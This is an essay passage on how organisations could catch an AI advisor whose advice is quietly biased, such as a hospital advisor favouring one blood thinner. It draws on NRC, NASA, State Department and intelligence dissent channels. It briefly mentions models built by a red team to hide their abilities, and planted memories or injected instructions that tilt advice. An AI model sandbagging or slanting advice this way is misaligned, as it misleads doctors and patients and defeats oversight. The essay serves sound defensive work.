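Even a well-functioning Dissent Channel would be a poor way to raise doubts about an AI advisor. Suppose a diplomat notices that the department's advisor keeps playing down one government's abuses. The 1998 rules exclude management issues that aren't significantly related to policy. They also exclude contractors, who might maintain the software. The diplomat could dissent from a policy based on the advice, but the department would probably defend the policy in its reply, and nobody would inspect the advisor.

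USAID had a separate channel with a wider scope, and it led to something close to the correction of a tilt. In 2013 José Garzón, a USAID officer, used it to complain that the agency had too few Hispanic staff. POGO reports that the agency then examined a hiring rule that removed applicants without a master's degree to make a huge pool manageable. The rule was removing a disproportionate share of minority applicants, and the agency changed its standards. Each rejection had followed a defensible rule, but Garzón could complain about the overall result without proving that any single rejection was wrong. He still felt that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat", so the agency may not have told him what his complaint had achieved.

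### Channels that have to reach an answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, goes further than the State Department. Its process for "differing professional opinions" dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. According to POGO's 2020 description, a dissent goes to a panel of at least three people, from outside the disputing parties' chains of command where possible. The dissenter proposes candidates for one seat. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with everyone involved, reads internal documents, interviews staff and sends its findings to a senior official, who must make a decision. An employee who loses can appeal.

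A hospital panel with these powers could demand the advisor's system prompt and run paired questions, which a doctor with a suspicion usually can't do. In the NRC's process, an employee's 2019 dissent about reactor fuel failed at first, but on appeal it led the agency to clarify its policies.

Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC now aims to finish in 11 to 21 business days. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else. A screening tool will rank each case by its importance to safety, and the agency won't spend new resources on an issue it has already addressed.

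These filters are sensible for engineering disputes, but both would work against a report about product B. The drug is suitable, so the complaint would rank low. A fifth doctor's complaint would look like a duplicate of the first four, even though the repetition is the best evidence that something is wrong.

Under NASA's rules, a contested decision normally goes on hold while the dissent is resolved, and a manager who wants to proceed has to accept responsibility for the risk. A hospital could likewise stop using its AI advisor for blood thinners while somebody checks it. The disruption would be small, because doctors could go back to the guidelines for that one topic.

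### The intelligence ombuds

American intelligence analysts can take complaints about bias, political pressure and poor analytic methods to an ombuds, an official who handles them confidentially. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, allows the ombuds to counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries.

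The standards cover an analyst's methods as well as sources, so an analyst could complain that an assessment relied on an AI summary without explaining how reliable the summary was. But each complaint would concern one assessment, while an AI advisor that leaves out inconvenient reports could affect dozens across several agencies. Analysts outside ODNI normally have to complain within their own agency first, which scatters the complaints further.

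The ombuds is well placed to connect them, because the directive lets the office take up concerns that span agencies and requires it to set requirements for tracking and categorizing complaints. Adding a category for AI advisors would be an easy improvement. The CIA has its own ombudsman, who must survey the agency's staff every year about analytic objectivity under *50 U.S.C. § 3525*. A survey can pick up unease that nobody would put in a formal complaint, so it should include a question about whether the AI advisor seems to favor certain conclusions.

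The ombudsman's independence is a bigger problem. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, object that the ombudsman answers to the same leadership that would apply political pressure. They are fierce critics of that leadership, but the directive confirms that the ombudsman reports to one of ODNI's deputy directors. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reports that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, fired two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after the council contradicted the president. Gabbard presented the firings as a move against politicization. According to Curlee and Feinberg, the council's chair had refused a request to "rethink" the assessment.

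Those disputes were over a conclusion and did not involve AI. But an analyst who says that an advisor is biased toward a conclusion the leadership likes also casts doubt on that conclusion, and may expect the same treatment.

### Assigning someone to disagree

An organization can assign someone to disagree instead of relying on people brave enough to volunteer. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal whatever they think of it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review combined laboratory experiments on this method and found that it led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. This is encouraging because a doctor with an AI advisor is in much the same position as the people who got only the recommendation.

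Sincere dissenters seem to work even better than devil's advocates. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a real dissenter stimulated more original thinking than a devil's advocate, who tended to make people think of further reasons for what they already believed.

Schwenk's review measured the quality of decisions, and Nemeth's team measured the thoughts and solutions that people produced. Neither measured whether a group discovered that its source of advice was biased. In the invented hospital, a devil's advocate who argued for product A at every case meeting could always find good reasons, and might persuade people to prescribe more of it, without anyone learning that the advisor was biased. The advocate would be more useful if given three months of the advisor's recommendations and asked to argue that it favors somebody.

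A red team is a group that attacks its own side's plan or system as an adversary would. In the audit led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team built the models that were hiding their abilities. A hospital's red team could alter a test copy of the advisor and have staff use it on invented patients. The reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose would show who rejects a planted mistake. A red team could also measure how many doctors report a suspicion, whether anyone connects their reports, and how long the hospital takes to switch the advisor off. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

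### Why a tilt produces no incident reports

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients. Staff hadn't considered most of the missing events reportable. A follow-up in 2025 found that hospitals were still failing to capture about half of harmful events. Injuries to patients are much easier to recognize than slanted advice.

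In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health and technology organizations, published guidance on using AI. It encourages hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially, for example to patient safety organizations, which collect reports from many hospitals. That could solve the problem of scattered reports, because an odd answer that means little at one hospital becomes a good reason to investigate if ten hospitals get it from the same vendor's AI. The public AI Incident Database also gathers cases from many places, but it relies heavily on news coverage, so it mostly contains harm that somebody has already noticed.

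All these schemes start with an incident, and the invented hospital doesn't have one. If its 100 doctors each prescribe a blood thinner twice a week, the tilt sends about 23 extra patients a week to product B. Every one of them gets a suitable drug. Some patients will bleed, and their doctors may report it, but bleeding is a known risk of all three drugs. Suppose 2% of patients on each drug have a serious bleed. Product B's share of the bleeding reports would then rise from 33% to 45%, only because more patients take it. A safety officer investigating the rise would find the same 2% rate for each drug and correctly conclude that B is no more dangerous than the others.

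The reporting form therefore needs a place for doctors to describe patterns, such as the advisor repeatedly choosing drug B, and to note that no patient has come to harm. Such a report can't prove that the advice is tilted, but the people who monitor the pooled records can use it to decide which drugs to count.

Confidentiality makes people more willing to report, but it can remove useful evidence. In one NASA safety system, staff mail their concerns to a contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA sees them. People used it at least 808 times in its first 33 years. With AI advice, removing identifying details might delete which user account received the answer and when, and investigators need both to find a planted memory or a brief change to the system prompt. The outside body that receives the reports should keep those details and check for such tampering itself.

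### Contradicting a system with a good record

Fear of speaking up is common even at agencies whose job is to find faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2015 only 68% of the nuclear regulator's staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. According to the same group's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing professional opinion process. The Project On Government Oversight notes that a third of Federal Reserve employees in 2013 thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things.

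In a 2016 survey, 100% of the respondents who had used the NRC's process said it had brought them negative consequences. This figure deserves less weight because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, the published result doesn't give the number of respondents, so it could be a single person.

The manager who bought an AI advisor can retaliate against staff who question it, and the advisor's good record gives everyone else a reason to side with it. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the doctor is right only 23% of the time. A manager who always backs the advisor will therefore usually be correct, and the doctor will soon have a reputation for false alarms. Junior staff, who are right less often and have more to lose, will probably be the first to stop raising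 concerns.

This reasoning is fair for a dispute about one patient, but not for a tilt toward one product. The three drugs are equivalent, so when the doctor prefers product A and the advisor recommends B, both are right. The advisor's accuracy on sepsis or antibiotics doesn't show whether it favors one of them. The manager should ask which product the advisor picks when it disagrees with doctors, and a doctor's notebook is better evidence of that than the advisor's score.

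### What a useful report contains

"The AI seems biased toward B" gives an investigator almost nothing to check. A better report contains enough detail for someone to repeat the question and compare it with other reports:

| What to include | Example |
|---|---|
| **The full question and answer** | Copied from the screen, with the references |
| **Date, time and account** | March 3, 10:40, the doctor's own work account |
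| **What the advisor had read** | The patient's record and one guideline |
| **What the doctor expected** | Product A, written down before opening the advisor |
| **Whether it happens again** | B in four of five new conversations |
| **Any pattern** | 11 of the last 14 disagreements about B were in its favor |
| **What happened to the patient** | Received A, no harm |

The first three rows help an investigator look for a planted memory, an injected instruction or a recent update. The row about patterns is the most useful for detecting a tilt. If the disagreements were equally likely to go either way, at least 11 of 14 would favor B only about 3% of the time. That is enough to justify a proper test, though it doesn't prove a tilt.

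Doctors should be able to submit a report with most of these rows empty, because a long form would discourage them from reporting the vague unease that often comes first. They also shouldn't have to name a cause, because most people will hesitate to accuse a vendor of tampering but may be willing to write that an answer looked odd.

The hospital should send every report to one office, no matter who receives it first. That office can check within a day whether the answer was a seeded error, rerun the question and search for similar reports. It needs the authority to suspend the advisor on the affected topic, and someone other than the manager who bought the advisor should decide when to switch it back on. If the office finds nothing, it should tell the doctor which tests it ran, so that the next person with the same suspicion can suggest a different test.
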